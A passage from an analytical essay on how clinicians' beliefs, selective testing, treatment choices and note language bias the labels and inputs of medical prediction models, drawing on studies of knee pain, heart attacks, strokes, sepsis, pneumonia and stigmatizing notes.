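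The network predicted pain better than the grade even among patients of the same race, which it could not have done just by recognizing race from the X-ray and using it as a shortcut. Networks trained on diverse sets of patients reduced the racial gap an average of 4.9 times as much as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large set without any Black patients.

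The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain scores, and the grade for only 10%. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network used. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the network's predictions instead of the grade could raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decided.

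Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing a shared diagnostic error that a model could inherit. Radiologists who rely on the grade overlook valid signs, as the Chapmans' clinicians did with the Rorschach. But the study does not show that any feature the grade includes is worthless.

Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, discuss the study and give a practical reason why developers keep using judgment labels. Every hospital stores X-rays along with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays matched with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

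These studies establish that models reproduce whatever the label measures, which the third premise requires. None of them showed a model learning a sign that clinicians wrongly believed in, so evidence that the label contained an invalid association must come from other sources.

### Models that predict the next recorded event

Some recent models treat a patient's history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The developer therefore doesn't choose a single label for them to predict.

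Delphi-2M, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from the histories of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It predicts death as well as which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will have next and when. The researchers then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark. Epic, a major American supplier of electronic health records, announced a family of larger models the same year. These learned from 115 billion events, including diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions, in the records of 118 million patients. To estimate the risk of an event, such a model generates many possible futures for a patient and counts how many include the event.

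These models are trained to predict the next entry in the record, which may be a clinician's conclusion (a diagnosis code), a clinician's action (a prescription), a measurement (a potassium level) or an outcome (death). For a measurement, the model has to predict the test order as well as the result. The training loss does not distinguish among these kinds of entry.

A next-event model trained on the invented hospital's records would predict the diagnoses its clinicians make, including the mistaken ones, and the events that follow, such as treatment for a disease the patient does not have. If the disease is often fatal and treatment makes little difference, the model would also learn that patients with and without the sign die at the same rate. It would then reproduce the clinicians' false association when asked to predict a diagnosis, but its predictions of death would be evidence against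 that association.

This is an advantage over a model trained only on diagnoses, but it is easily missed, because a physician who wants help with a diagnosis will naturally ask for the probability of that diagnosis. The usual tests will not reveal the problem, because they compare the model's predictions with later entries in the same kind of records. Epic's models did well on a wide range of such tests, often matching or beating models built for a single task. For a condition defined only by clinicians' opinions, a high score means that the model predicts those opinions well.

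Delphi-2M's predictions partly reflect how its training records were collected. The records came from UK Biobank, which combines information from hospitals, family doctors and participants themselves, but not every source is available for every person. The developers found that, as a result, people whose earlier diagnoses came from hospital records received higher risk estimates for conditions that hospitals usually record, such as sepsis. As with the stroke predictors, the error comes from how diagnoses were recorded, not from a false belief about a sign.

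### Whether more records can lead to the right diagnosis

*The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare*, a preprint from April 2026, makes a much stronger claim, that no model trained on medical records can converge on correct diagnoses, however many records it has. Its argument starts from the true relation between a patient's symptoms and diseases, and adds three distortions that do not shrink as the data grow:

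learned relation = true relation + measurement error + multimorbidity + selection

Measurement error means clinicians record symptoms that patients don't have or omit ones they do. Multimorbidity means patients often have several diseases, and one can hide the symptoms of another. Selection means records cover only people who sought and obtained care. The preprint also includes a simulation in which the true relation is known. The error of a model trained on distorted data levelled off above zero, while the error of one trained on clean data kept falling.

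The preprint's central point about data is correct, because adding records does not remove a systematic error. The preprint also notes that constant error rates could in principle be corrected, and that the difficulty comes from rates that vary with the clinician, hospital and software.

But the argument does not show that the resulting diagnoses will be bad. A model can have the wrong probabilities and still rank diseases in the right order, as it does when a and b are constant. If the errors are uneven, they may still be too small to change which disease ranks first. The preprint acknowledges that it does not measure its three distortions, but it treats their sum as a minimum distance from the truth. This does not follow, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

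Its evidence on measurement error also concerns a different stage of the process, namely what is recorded in the notes. It cites a survey in which one in five patients who read their clinical notes found a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. Most of these mistakes need not involve a wrong diagnosis. A symptom missing from the inputs makes a model less certain, whereas a false diagnosis used as a label trains it to give the wrong answer.

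The argument from multimorbidity, that 100 common diseases can occur in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, is weaker because a model does not have to see every combination. It can learn what heart failure and diabetes each do to a patient, and how they interact, from far fewer cases. Its data will still lack some rare interactions, which most physicians have not seen either. The preprint also says that 2¹⁰⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, and the usual estimate for the atoms is around 10⁸⁰.

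The preprint assumes that, at best, language models learn diagnosis from US medical records, but most also learn from textbooks and research. Its experiment measures how stable GPT-4o's diagnoses are, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model and long out of date. Instability is also a different fault from converging on a wrong answer. It resembles individual noise, and taking the most common of several answers would remove much of it.

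The preprint is best read as an argument against trusting size alone. It gives a good reason to expect that some false associations will survive in any model trained only on records, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which ones will survive or how much they matter.

### Diagnoses without an independent outcome

For some conditions, no later event could prove a clinician right or wrong. No blood test or scan can confirm most psychiatric diagnoses, which rest on what patients say and how they behave. Tests can't confirm migraine or irritable bowel syndrome either, although they can help rule out other explanations.

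Clinicians often disagree about such conditions. In trials of the current American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, the DSM-5, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Their agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was good for post-traumatic stress disorder, at 0.67, but only 0.28 for major depression. When no further fact can settle a disagreement, it is unclear what p(x) refers to. A model trained on the diagnoses can at most estimate what share of clinicians would make each diagnosis.

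Whether a sign can be invalid then depends partly on how the profession defines the condition. Insomnia is one of the nine symptoms that the manual lists for a major depressive episode, so its link with the diagnosis is valid by definition, even if insomnia is useless for predicting how patients fare. Atypical eyes in a drawing are not on any such list, so researchers can test the claim that they reveal suspiciousness.

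They can do so without a perfect outcome label, by using a judgment that the sign could not have influenced, such as one from an interviewer who assesses each patient carefully and never sees the drawing. The interviewer will make mistakes, but there is no reason for them to be more common among patients who draw unusual eyes. The error rates are then the same whether or not the sign is present, and the formula implies that a worthless sign will look worthless. Goldberg's uncontaminated samples had this advantage, because the clinic staff had diagnosed those patients without the test results.

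An opinion from a clinician who is blind to a sign can therefore be a better training label than an event that depends on the sign. For example, if clinicians admit more patients with a certain sign to psychiatric wards because they believe the sign is dangerous, admission will seem to confirm the belief. Definitive tests have a related weakness, because results exist only for patients whom somebody chose to test. In their 2022 study of heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that physicians tested some patients too readily and others not enough.

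A developer can also train a model to predict, instead of the diagnosis, an outcome that matters to the patient, such as a suicide attempt, a return to work or improvement on a particular drug. These outcomes don't necessarily show which diagnosis was correct, since patients with the same diagnosis may respond differently to a drug and patients with different diagnoses may respond alike. If the purpose is to choose a treatment, drug response may be the better target, provided that the records include enough patients who received each drug for reasons unrelated to the sign.

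Blind judgments are hardest to get when the sign is part of the patient's manner. An interviewer can avoid seeing a drawing or a questionnaire but has to hear the patient speak. If psychiatrists wrongly treat a flat tone of voice as evidence of a disorder, an independent interviewer with the same training will hear the same tone and may well draw the same conclusion. A written transcript would hide the tone, but it would also hide any valid signs in the voice.

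## Outcomes recorded only for patients whom clinicians test or treat

For a condition that a test can confirm or rule out, such as a blocked artery or bacteria in the blood, a developer could train a model on test results instead of clinicians' opinions. The fourth premise of the argument is that these outcome labels would expose a false association. But the labels are selective, because they exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. In a 2016 talk, *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Mullainathan counted selective labels among the common and damaging reasons why researchers misuse predictions in health.

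### How a belief about testing hides disease

Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients, and a certain disease is equally common, at 5%, among patients with and without a certain symptom. The physicians wrongly believe the symptom is a sign of the disease, so they test half of the patients who have it and a tenth of the rest. The test is always right, and within each group the choice of whom to test is unrelated to who has the disease.

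| | With the symptom | Without the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Have the disease | 100 | 400 |
| Get the test | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cases found | 50 | 40 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 360 |

If a developer labels every untested patient as healthy, the recorded rate of disease is 2.5% with the symptom and 0.5% without it. In the formula for label errors, the false-positive rate a is zero and the false-negative rate b is the share of patients who go untested, which leaves

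recorded rate = share tested × true risk

The physicians' belief has influenced the labels, although no label records a physician's opinion. A definitive test confirmed every positive label, so a developer who checked those labels would find no errors.

Using the model can make the problem worse. If the hospital gives all 1,800 tests to the patients the model ranks highest, it will find 90 cases among patients with the symptom and none among the others. A second model trained on those results would learn rates of 4.5% and 0% for the two groups.

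Training only on tested patients works in this example because 5% of them have the disease, both with and without the symptom. It fails if physicians choose whom to test more carefully in one group than in the other. Suppose they test the 800 sickest-looking patients without the symptom and find 160 cases. The disease rate among tested patients is now 20% without the symptom and 5% with it, so a symptom with no diagnostic value seems to lower the risk of disease.

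### Unequal testing

Developers have practical reasons for labeling untested patients as healthy. Clinicians order most tests for only a small share of patients, and a model trained only on those patients may not work for others. Some definitions of sepsis also require a blood culture, so a patient who never had one does not meet them.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when this practice makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. Missing tests need not harm the ranking if physicians test everyone above a certain level of true risk, because the cases they miss are all at the lower end and the labels still put patients in the right order. But physicians must then give signs the same relative weight that they have in the true risk, and a false belief about a sign breaks that condition. In simulations, the gap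 in accuracy between the groups widened as the researchers moved the rule that determined disease in one group further from the rule that determined testing.

The difference in AUC grew with the number of missed cases when the simulated physicians neglected a group at higher average risk, but it never exceeded about 0.01 when they neglected the lower-risk group, because that group had fewer cases to miss.

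Actual differences in testing can be much smaller than in these examples. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at two US teaching hospitals, matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture. If infections were equally common in both groups and physicians found them in proportion to testing, the recorded infection rate would be about 8% lower for Black patients. Troponin testing, which checks the blood for signs of heart muscle damage, was more common among Black patients (19.3%) than White patients (17.2%). Matching cannot show which group the physicians tested appropriately.

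*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a correction that trains one model on tested patients only and another to predict who gets tested. The method keeps each tested patient's test result and gives each untested patient the first model's estimate as a provisional label. It then retrains the first model on all patients, updates the provisional labels, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. During retraining, a penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, most strongly for those whom clinicians would usually have tested.

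In one set of simulations, the method raised the median AUC from 0.657 to 0.787, although training on tested patients alone did slightly better, at 0.815. The researchers also used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture. They hid many of the sepsis labels according to invented testing rules, some of which gave too much weight to particular signs. The corrected model reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels and better than that of a model trained on tested patients alone.

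The method provides no information about groups of patients whom clinicians never test. If physicians were so sure a sign ruled out a disease that they tested no patient with that sign, no reanalysis of the test results could prove them wrong. The method also assumes that the records include every factor related to both the decision to test and the disease, but emergency department records often don't.

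### Tests for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined such decisions in their 2022 study of heart attacks, which they define as new blockages in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into these arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. If there is one, the cardiologist can open it during the same procedure with a small tube called a stent. Before catheterization, a physician can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder than usual.

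The data covered 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or metastatic cancer, who might be too frail for invasive treatment. Physicians ordered one of the two tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then received a stent or bypass surgery.

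The model learned to predict which tests would lead to treatment for a blockage. Its inputs were 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including age, the main symptom, and two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. Using treatment as the label assumes that cardiologists treat the blockages they find and nothing else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in a 2021 appendix that a cardiologist would not put a patient through emergency catheterization without intending to treat a blockage. If cardiologists treat too often, the study would count some wasteful tests as useful and understate the waste.

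The model separated useful tests from wasteful ones. Among tested patients whose records were not used in training, 55% of those in the top tenth of predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 1% of those in the bottom tenth. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, while testing the highest-risk fifth cost about $46,000. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests. These results don't depend on assumptions about untested patients, because everyone in the comparison had a test.

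The evidence that physicians also tested too little is less direct. Only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group were tested, and nobody knows what a test would have found in the others. The researchers did not trust the model's predictions for the untested patients, which implied 2,738 more blockages among those at high risk, ten times as many as physicians had found in the same records.

Instead, they counted how many untested patients died, had a dangerous heart rhythm, or received a late heart attack diagnosis, confirmed by troponin results, over the next 30 days. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is at least 2%. The rate was 1.1% among untested patients overall, but 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients. The true rates may be higher, because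 events other than death were recorded only if the patient returned to the same health system.

### What physicians know and the records omit

The main objection to the study is that physicians have information that the model lacks, such as how a patient looks or describes the pain. They may have good reasons, not recorded in the data, for leaving a patient untested.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that their model often overestimated the risk of untested patients. It had learned from patients whom physicians found worrying, and so overestimated risk for people with similar records whom physicians did not find worrying. The main model did not use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

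The later events answer part of the objection, because few of the high-risk untested patients would have had a heart attack or died within a month if physicians had correctly judged them to be safe. However, physicians might have recognized the danger but not tested these patients because they judged them unfit for treatment. The researchers therefore looked for patients whom nobody seemed to have suspected of heart trouble, meaning those without an ECG, which physicians normally order on even a slight suspicion. In the highest-risk quarter, 19% of patients had neither an ECG nor a definitive test, and 4.3% of these patients had an adverse event, still more than twice the 2% threshold.

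A natural experiment provided more direct evidence. The staff who first assess arriving patients can influence whether a physician orders a test, and they change with each shift. High-risk patients who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most, and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. Arriving on a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on survival across all patients, but in the highest-risk fifth it lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

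This comparison assumes that similar patients arrive on every shift and that the shift affects survival only through testing. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ significantly between shifts. The second assumption is harder to check. If testing rose by only three percentage points, most of the extra tests would have had to save a life, which is not believable. In another estimate from the study, the testing rate for the highest-risk patients differed much more between shifts, from 6% to 32%, which implies roughly one life saved for every ten extra tests. More alert staff may also have helped high-risk patients in other ways, such as by monitoring them more closely. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

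The researchers found the same pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people. About 53% of the tests were wasteful, and for every 100 tests physicians ordered, they failed to order at least 18 others that they should have. These data lacked ECGs, troponin results and shift times, so the researchers could not repeat their main checks.

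### Simple rules and chest pain

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then asked why physicians chose the wrong patients. They built risk models with increasing numbers of variables and compared each one with the test results and with the physicians' decisions to test. The model that best matched the test results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched the physicians' decisions used 49. Physicians mostly gave sensible weights to the facts they used but neglected many others that were individually minor, especially past laboratory results and vital signs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had concluded nearly the opposite, that people use rules that are too complex and formulas do better because they are simpler.

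Physicians also gave some facts too much weight. Chest pain raises the risk of a blockage, but patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. The excess testing was greatest for the symptoms most typical of a blockage (those with a high likelihood ratio), which suggests a form of base-rate neglect.

A model trained to predict test orders would copy this emphasis on chest pain. The model trained on test results gave chest pain less weight, which supports the fourth premise. But chest pain is a valid sign, so the study shows that training on outcomes can correct an exaggerated association, not that it can reveal a worthless one.

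Selective testing could also have produced some of the apparent exaggeration. If physicians test people without chest pain only when something else worries them, a model trained on the tested patients will underestimate how much chest pain raises a patient's risk. The researchers call their evidence about physicians' psychology suggestive, partly because information missing from the data could affect it.

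### Missed strokes

Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied 1,368,560 emergency visits in Florida by patients with symptoms that can indicate a stroke. They usually counted a visit for similar symptoms as a missed stroke if a hospital diagnosed a stroke within the next 14 days. By this measure, physicians missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in other patients.

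A model trained on inferred strokes to avoid copying physicians' errors achieved an AUC of 0.79. Among patients in the same tenth of predicted risk, physicians tested Black patients 24% less often than others.

Philip and Ozkaya attribute more than 90% of the gap in missed strokes to testing, but this figure depends on their definition of a test. A basic CT scan, which often fails to show a stroke, counts as a test only if the physician then diagnosed a stroke or ordered further imaging. A patient who went home after a basic scan that looked normal therefore counts as untested. This is reasonable if the physician should have ordered another scan, but it classifies some errors of diagnosis as errors of testing.

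The label also has weaknesses. After about 257,000 visits, the data show no further contact between the patient and the health system, and the researchers accepted the first physician's diagnosis. They also counted a minor stroke that resolved by itself as a missed stroke if the physician failed to recognize it and a full stroke followed within 14 days. Most importantly, a return visit reveals a missed stroke only if the second clinician recognizes it, so the label does not capture errors that both clinicians make.

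### Deaths that treatment prevented

Clinicians don't need to order a test to record a death, so using death as the outcome avoids the problem of missing results. It can still be misleading, because clinicians try to prevent death and try hardest for the patients they consider most at risk.

The standard example comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe how one program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

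Suppose that 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients would die with ordinary care, but the patients with asthma receive intensive care, which lowers their death rate to 5%. A model trained on records of which patients died will correctly predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and a 10% risk for the others. If a hospital then treats the patients with asthma at home because their predicted risk is low, 15% of them will die.

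The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because nobody could see what else they had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same rule about asthma but in a form that people could find and change. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that was more accurate than logistic regression and graphed each fact's contribution. Using records of 14,199 patients, it again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care also explained the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, and proposed removing or editing them if further investigation confirmed this.

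In this case, the clinicians were right and the outcome label was misleading. A developer who always trusted recorded outcomes over clinicians' opinions would have replaced a valid association with a dangerous one. But letting experts edit the model is also risky, because an expert with a false belief may remove an accurate pattern that contradicts it.

### Predictions that cause the outcome

Clinicians can also make a harmful belief look correct by withholding a useful treatment from patients whom they expect to do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows, and reserves treatment for the patients with the longest predicted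 survival. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. When it treats everyone, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast tumors survive for six months. When it stops treating fast tumors, only 20 of those patients survive, and still 60 with slow tumors. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though using it led to 20 more deaths within six months.

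Checking the model's calibration would show that something had changed, because patients with fast tumors now survive half as often as the model predicts. But it would not show whether the change was good or bad, because a model's predictions also become wrong when it helps doctors save high-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not improved treatment. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The researchers recommend randomized trials that give only some caregivers access to the model and compare patient outcomes between the two groups.

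Even without a model, clinicians' false beliefs about treatment can change who survives, and the resulting records may then become training data. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%, but physicians wrongly believe it is futile for patients with a certain sign. They treat 20% of patients with the sign and 80% of those without it. Survival will be 44% with the sign and 56% without it, so a model trained on accurately recorded deaths will learn that the sign predicts death, even though both groups would survive at the same rate if treated alike. Comparing only treated patients would correct this, since 60% survive in both groups, but only if physicians had no unrecorded reasons for choosing whom to treat.

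### Choosing between outcome and judgment labels

An outcome label is better than a judgment label when the sign in question affects neither whether anyone records the outcome nor the patient's care. A hospital that tests nearly everyone nearly meets the first condition, as with the blood cultures in Chang and Wiens's sepsis data. Staffing differences can also help if they change who gets tested but are unrelated to the patients. Without near-universal testing or such staffing differences, results from tested patients can still show which tests were wasteful, as they did for heart attacks.

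When clinicians use the sign to decide whom to test or treat, a judgment made blind to the sign is a better label than the recorded outcome, as it is for psychiatric diagnoses, provided that every patient is assessed. If the only available judgment comes from clinicians who saw the sign and believe in it, neither that judgment nor the recorded outcome is a safe label.

An imperfect outcome label can still be informative if the direction of its bias is known. When a developer counts untested patients as healthy, extra testing can only add to the recorded cases. If physicians test patients with a certain sign five times as often as others and catch a larger share of their cases, but the recorded rate of disease is no higher among them, the sign does not indicate a higher risk of disease. A higher recorded rate would be much weaker evidence that the sign does indicate a higher risk, because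 the extra testing could have produced the increase.

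## What notes and test orders reveal of clinicians' suspicions and attitudes

Clinicians' beliefs can influence a model's predictions through its inputs, even when the outcome label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Much of a medical record exists because a clinician decided to look for something or write it down. A model trained to predict deaths, for example, may use the fact that somebody ordered a blood test in the middle of the night, or that a physician wrote that the patient "claims" to be in pain.

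### The timing of blood tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well a laboratory test order predicts survival, separately from the test's result. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006, and checked who was alive three years later. For each of 272 common tests, they compared patients who had the test with those who did not, adjusting for age, sex and race. Having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the tests, regardless of the result.

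A high white blood cell count, for example, can indicate an infection, and a low one can indicate failing bone marrow. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among those tested at 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. The patients tested at 4 am fared worse despite their normal results because physicians generally see only sick patients at that hour. Survival also varied with the time since the previous test. It was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and 97.4% for those with a low count after a gap of at least a year.

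Some of these differences have causes other than physicians' suspicions. Early-morning tests are more common among patients staying in the hospital, which explained some but not all of the link between the hour of a test and survival. For 22 of the tests, including cholesterol, patients who had the test were more likely to survive, probably because physicians order such tests at routine checkups.

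Agniel and colleagues also compared how well the timing of tests and their results predicted survival. Timing did better for 118 of the 174 tests for which either improved the prediction. However, those models used two consecutive tests, and much of timing's advantage came from the interval between them. When the models used only one test, the result was the best single predictor for 126 tests, and the hour or day was the best for 118. The models were also deliberately simple, with one type of test and the patient's age, sex and race. The comparison establishes that orders carry a lot of information, but a fuller model could get more from the results.

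Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with a life-threatening illness (class 4 on the anesthesiologists' scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

Researchers can mistake testing patterns for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

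### Predictions from clinicians' actions

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data created by clinicians' decisions from data that measure the patient. When a physician orders a troponin test that isn't routine, the order reflects the physician's judgment, while the troponin level reflects the patient's heart. A routine order reflects neither, because everyone in that situation gets one.

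In the study that Yang and colleagues cited, models using administrative data alone performed nearly as well as published models that had used full records from two hospitals. The administrative data included charges from 973 US hospitals, which listed the tests, drugs and procedures from the first calendar day of each stay but not the results. The models also received demographic data and details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency.

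| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

"Close" overstates how similar the results in the first row are. The charges model ranked 11% of pairs of patients wrongly, more than twice the 5% for the model with full records. But the charges model was at a disadvantage, since it had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. The two sets of models were also tested on different patients.

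It is harder to say how much of the charges model's success came from clinicians' suspicions. Simpler models given only demographic and admission details captured most of the predictive information. Some charges, such as the bill for a breathing machine, also reflect obvious illness. The results show that a model can do well without any measurements of the patient's body, but they don't show that it does so by using clues to what physicians suspected.

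The meaning of a clinician's action also depends on its setting. A troponin test is routine for someone with chest pain, but in a patient recovering from a hip operation it suggests that someone has become worried. Consistent with this, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on everyone.

### When borrowed suspicion helps and when it misleads

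A physician's suspicion can be good evidence, and a test order may be the only record of something the physician noticed but did not write down. The same order can also come from a false belief, and a model trained on the records cannot always distinguish the two cases.

In an invented example, physicians order overnight blood tests for 200 patients. They test 100 because the patients are visibly getting worse, and 30 of these patients die. They test the other 100 because of a sign they wrongly believe is a warning, and 5 of these die, the same rate as among patients who have no overnight test. If the record mentions neither the deterioration nor the sign, a model trained on correctly recorded deaths can use only the order, and it will predict a 17.5% risk of death for all 200 patients. This is closer to the truth than 5% for the patients who are getting worse, but for the other 100, the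 physicians' false belief has led the model to predict 3.5 times the actual risk.

If the record includes the worthless sign, the model can learn that an overnight test means little in patients who have it. An outcome label then corrects the error, as the fourth premise requires. The risk of this error is greatest when physicians act on a sign but do not record it.

An alarm based on a physician's own suspicion gives that physician no new information, even if the suspicion is well founded. In the example, the odds of death are about four times as high for patients with an overnight test as for those without one. Suppose a physician orders the test because a patient seems to have a 20% risk of dying, and the order triggers the model's alarm. If the physician took the alarm as new evidence, they would multiply the odds of 1:4 by four and estimate a 50% risk, counting the same suspicion twice.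 The alarm would be more useful to a colleague who has just come on duty and has not seen the patient.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related problem. A physician orders a test to check for a dangerous condition, and the normal result rules it out, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The physician may then order more tests to find out what the model has detected, and those orders could raise the predicted risk again.

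A model that relies on clinicians' suspicion also fails when practice changes. If a hospital starts drawing every patient's blood at 4 am, the time of the draw no longer indicates which patients worried the staff, and a model trained on older records will overestimate everyone's risk. The timing of the prediction matters for a similar reason. The early Epic Sepsis Model lost its apparent predictive ability when evaluators excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to plan treatment.

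These problems matter less when nobody uses the prediction to make decisions about individual patients. A hospital can reasonably use its physicians' current suspicions to estimate how many nurses it will need tomorrow. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing a model of clinicians' actions with one that reads a scan directly. If the physicians act as though a patient's risk is low but the scan model predicts high risk, somebody should look at the scan again.

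Developers can measure how much a model depends on clinicians' test-ordering habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, acknowledges that clinicians often order tests because they suspect a problem, and includes control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes to the model's predictions.

### Doubt and blame in clinical notes

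A test order may reveal which disease a clinician suspects, and a note can also reveal the clinician's attitude toward the patient. Stigmatizing language, in which a clinician doubts, blames or disparages the patient, can influence the next person who reads the note.

In a 2018 experiment, Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents (physicians in postgraduate training) one of two notes about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The neutral note said he "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatizing one said he was "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". The stigmatizing note also included irrelevant details that suggested poverty, such as that he had spent time with friends outside a McDonald's. The researchers took its wording from real records at the participants' medical center.

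Readers of the stigmatizing note had a more negative attitude toward the patient than readers of the neutral note, averaging 20.3 instead of 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. The residents also chose how to treat the pain, and they treated it less aggressively if they had read the stigmatizing note, scoring 4.7 instead of 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. Of all those who read the stigmatizing note, 45% thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude toward the patient. Residents had more negative attitudes than medical students whichever note they read, so clinical training did not appear to protect against such attitudes.

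A false belief can also spread from one clinician to another through notes. If a second clinician believes the first one's note and repeats its doubts, the record contains two skeptical notes based on one clinician's observation, and a model would treat them as two pieces of evidence.

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for such doubts in 13,065,081 notes by 12,027 clinicians at one large US health system. They trained a language model to recognize terms that undermine a patient's credibility, such as "insists" in "insists he has stopped drinking", and to ignore harmless uses, such as a patient who insists on seeing a cardiologist. These terms appeared in 0.82% of the notes. After adjusting for patients' age, insurance, diagnoses and other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a note containing one were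 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, a difference of about two notes in every 1,000. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to describe the patient as a good historian, meaning someone who gives a reliable account of their illness.

The pattern varied by group and term. Notes about Asian patients contained fewer doubting terms than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients contained about as many. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, terms such as "drug-seeking" were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about others. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype.

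A higher rate of doubt does not prove error, since some patients do misremember or lie, and the researchers could not independently check who was telling the truth. They tried to allow for this by adjusting for factors including diagnoses of substance use disorder and severe mental illness, but those diagnoses also depend on clinicians' judgment. If clinicians diagnose substance use disorder too readily in Black patients, the adjustment would hide part of the bias the researchers were trying to isolate.

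Estimates of how common such language is vary widely with the definition. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a short list of terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and found them in 1 of every 40 hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites figures between 42.8% and 59.1%, depending on the type of note. In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, most of 54,936 admission notes contained language expressing doubt, but the study counted words such as "denies" and "complains", which physicians have used by convention for nearly 200 years. A model can learn little from a word that clinicians use about nearly everyone, unless they use it more about some patients than others, as they did in that study with Black patients.

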